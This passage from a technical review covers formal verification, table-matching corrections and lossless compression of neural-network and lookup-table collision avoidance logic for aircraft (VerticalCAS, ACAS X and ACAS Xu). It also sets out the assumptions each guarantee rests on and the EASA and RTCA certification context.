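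No proof can cover an intruder that manoeuvres without limits. In early work on the horizontal system, Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They note that their method fails in general if the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the ownship, because the intruder can then chase the ownship into an NMAC.

The benchmark's proofs assume constant horizontal closure and cover one countdown, from τ = 25 s to 15 s. The unsafe band ignores horizontal distance, so a change in closing speed can affect a benchmark verdict only by changing the networks' advice. If the intruder turned towards the ownship and τ dropped from 25 s to 12 s within a second, the networks would receive inputs that the proofs don't cover, and their advice could be worse. A change in closing speed matters more directly for proofs that check for an NMAC only at τ = 0, because an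 intruder that arrives early could meet the ownship while the ownship is still crossing the intruder's altitude.

The benchmark evaluates one network at one exact state, but altitude readings contain errors. An error of just over 6 ft is enough to put the ownship in the band, and Katz and colleagues note that transponders report altitude in discrete steps. ACAS X allows for such errors by taking a weighted average of each advisory's score over a set of possible states and picking the advisory with the best average. A proof about the real system would have to include the tracking software and the averaging.

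The proofs assume that the pilot responds immediately. If the pilot continues the descent for one more second, the verdict fails whatever the advice, because even a g/3 pull-up leaves at most 99.4 ft of vertical separation at step 2 from any altitude in the starting segment. This delay would not necessarily lead to an NMAC. With the five-second delay that TCAS assumes, the ownship descends to about 8 ft above the intruder's altitude, but it is more than 400 ft above by τ = 0 if the advice stays at CL1500. ACAS X's designers included a random pilot delay in the model they used to compute the table.

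**One intruder.** A second intruder can change the advice. ACAS X scores each advisory separately for each intruder, keeps the lower score, and issues the advisory whose lower score is highest. With invented scores for one intruder below and one above:

| | Climb | Descend | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder below | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Intruder above | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lower score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

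The system issues no advisory, although a climb is the best response to the intruder below. A proof that covered only that intruder would have assumed the climb.

These proofs do not model coordination between aircraft. When both aircraft carry TCAS or ACAS X, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". ACAS X enforces the message by adding a large penalty to the forbidden advisories. This should stop both aircraft from climbing at once, which two uncoordinated systems might advise. But it can also change a benchmark result, because "do not climb" would rule out the CL1500 advisory that keeps the −19.5 ft/s descent out of the band.

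### Networks with stored corrections

Christensen and colleagues tackle a narrower problem, which is that a network does not always give the same advice as the table it replaces. Their design, a *Safety Net*, stores a correction wherever the two differ. They trained nine VerticalCAS networks that include the intruder's vertical rate as an input, and ran each at all of its 4,053,465 table points. In flight, the system would

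1. round the measured state to the nearest table point;
2. look for that point among the stored corrections;
3. issue the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise run the network.

On average, the networks alone were right at 97.77% of the points. The other points need roughly 810,000 corrections, which take up 221.40 MiB, compared with 1.44 MiB for the networks. The total of 222.83 MiB would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. Each correction takes up about 280 bytes, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a 17-byte format would cut the total to 20 MiB.

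They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need, but ACAS X is a different and larger system. Their networks also learned only which advisory is best, not the scores. A plain list with one byte per table point would hold the same information for VerticalCAS in about 35 MiB, by hand arithmetic, and half a byte per point would reduce that to 17 MiB. The released Safety Net is six times the size of the one-byte list, so for VerticalCAS it makes a network match the table but does not yet save space over listing the advisories.

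The guarantee holds only at the table points. Near the benchmark's starting states, these points are 50 ft apart in altitude and 3 ft/s apart in climb rate. A Safety Net would therefore treat every altitude from −133 to −129 ft as −150 ft and give the advisory listed for an aircraft 17 to 21 ft higher than the real one. The four starting climb rates are each exactly halfway between two table values, so a descent at 19.5 ft/s would count as 18 or 21 ft/s, depending on how the software breaks ties.

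Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design for the horizontal system that avoids this. Its developers used network verifiers to check agreement throughout small boxes of states rather than at single points, but only for τ = 0 and one pair of aircraft speeds.

### Matching the table and keeping the aircraft apart

A Safety Net guarantees that the advice matches the table, while a closed-loop proof guarantees that the aircraft stay apart under stated assumptions, and neither guarantee implies the other.

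A network that reproduces its table perfectly also reproduces the table's faults, such as those Jeannin and colleagues found in a development version of ACAS X. Conversely, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that no near mid-air collision was reachable with networks that do not always match their table.

Christensen and colleagues call outputs "100% correct" when they match the table exactly. Matching the table is a sensible goal for a manufacturer that has to reproduce a standard whose logic others have already tested at length, but it does not show whether the table itself is safe.

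The two kinds of guarantee could be combined. Rounding makes the advice constant around each table point, and Bak and Tran's backward search relies on this property. That search could in principle prove separation for a Safety Net without a network verifier, but Christensen and colleagues do not attempt a closed-loop proof.

### Exact compression without a network

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses no neural network. Its figures are for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, which advises turns, so they do not apply to VerticalCAS. The horizontal part has five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has about 90 million states and takes up 944 MB.

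In a comparison of five of the 45 well-known prototype networks with the tables, the networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it requires a turn. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because "clear of conflict" covers a large part of the table.

A weak left turn in place of a strong one also counts as a mismatch, so the low figures do not directly show how many collisions would occur. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Julian and Kochenderfer say such prototypes were trained on an early version of the table, which may differ from the version used in the comparison. Each network is also designed for a single value of τ, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they tested it only on states with that value.

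Their alternative is a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. They number the table values of each variable and write the numbers in binary, which turns a state into 30 bits. The diagram tests one bit at a time until it reaches an answer. They merge branches that continue identically, and there are many of these because neighbouring states mostly share the same advisory. Putting the questions in a better order cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

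The finished diagrams are 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and give the table's advisory at every point. A plain list of advisories would need about 90 MB per table, so the diagrams are 30 to 50 times smaller.

An exact diagram also makes it practical to check the table itself. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that the developers of Reluplex had proposed and proved for some of the networks. All ten are sanity checks on single advisories, not claims about whole encounters. Four of them fail for at least one table, and every counterexample is an actual table entry. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table is wrong at those points or the property does not express what the designers wanted.

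The diagrams do not contain scores, so they cannot combine advice for several intruders (as Boniol and colleagues acknowledge), average over possible states, or interpolate between table points. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as rounding to the nearest point, but Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as interpolating. If the equipment interpolates, a diagram that is exact at every table point could still give different advice in flight. The VerticalCAS Safety Net has the same limitation because its networks do not learn the scores either.

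### What a regulator would ask for

Katz and colleagues describe how a conventional system gains approval. Industry committees at RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write performance standards. The standards for ACAS X include its logic as computer code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turn the standards into instructions for manufacturers and approve the installation on each type of aircraft.

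Most of the safety evidence is statistical. Engineers build models of typical encounters from radar recordings, simulate many of them, and compute the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. They also count unnecessary alerts and reversals. ACAS Xa went through 279 scripted test encounters and a nine-month evaluation on flights across the United States.

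Machine learning adds further questions. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants

- what the system is for and where its limits lie;
- whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions;
- how they selected the training data;
- whether the human's expected role is realistic;
- how they will detect worsening performance once the system is in use.

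The amount of evidence should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system.

EASA's Concept Paper on AI (Issue 2, March 2024) contains more detailed expectations. Christensen and colleagues quote several of its objectives, including numerical bounds on how well a network generalises, verification of its behaviour against requirements, and checks of its stability and robustness. They argue that a Safety Net meets these objectives by construction, because its developers check every table point. This is their reading, not an EASA decision, and it treats the table points as the whole operating range, although aircraft spend almost all their time between them.

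Much of this framework is still in draft. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports plans for a second proposal to bring them into the rules for specific areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Issue 3 of the Concept Paper. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), in a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target date for their joint standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives the date as 31 December 2026.

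### Where a bounded proof could fit

A bounded closed-loop proof fits most naturally into verification against requirements. A tool can check a requirement such as "From these starting states, with these pilot responses, the ownship stays outside the band for ten steps." The applicant would need separate evidence for each assumption, such as recorded pilot responses and measured tracking errors. Some monitoring data already exists, because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast information about every instruction to manoeuvre and the intruder that caused it. The benchmark's four short segments would cover far too few encounters for this kind of verification, though the cell-based proofs come closer.

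A bounded check could also help during development. The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between evaluating the logic and adjusting it. A check that takes seconds could run after every change, and a failed check can give engineers a specific encounter to study.

Supporters argue mainly that a proof rules out every violation within its assumptions, including those that nobody thought to simulate. Katz and colleagues point out that if an NMAC occurs once in a billion encounters, a reliable estimate of its rate takes billions of simulations. Engineers can reduce that number by sampling dangerous encounters more often. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest that their method could help certify neural networks for real aircraft.

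As Julian and Kochenderfer explain, even a very unlikely sequence of accelerations can make a proof fail, so the proof usually has to assume a narrower range of behaviour than the score table does. A simulation can include poor pilots as often as they occur, but a proof must either hold even if they always respond as badly as possible or leave them out. A successful proof also does not give the risk ratio that regulators already use.

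Christensen and colleagues object that formal verification has covered only selected properties and becomes computationally demanding as the range of inputs grows. The second objection is weaker for the small VerticalCAS networks, at least with a level intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer needed only 5.54 CPU-hours to analyse them for relative altitudes up to 3000 ft and vertical rates up to 2500 ft/min in either direction, although the score table extends to 8000 ft and 6000 ft/min.

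Exact compression raises doubt about whether a network is needed at all. The five ACAS Xu diagrams together take up about 12 MB and introduce no approximation errors at the table points. The best remaining argument for a network is that it can supply scores, which ACAS X uses to handle uncertain measurements, several intruders and coordination, none of which the benchmark includes.
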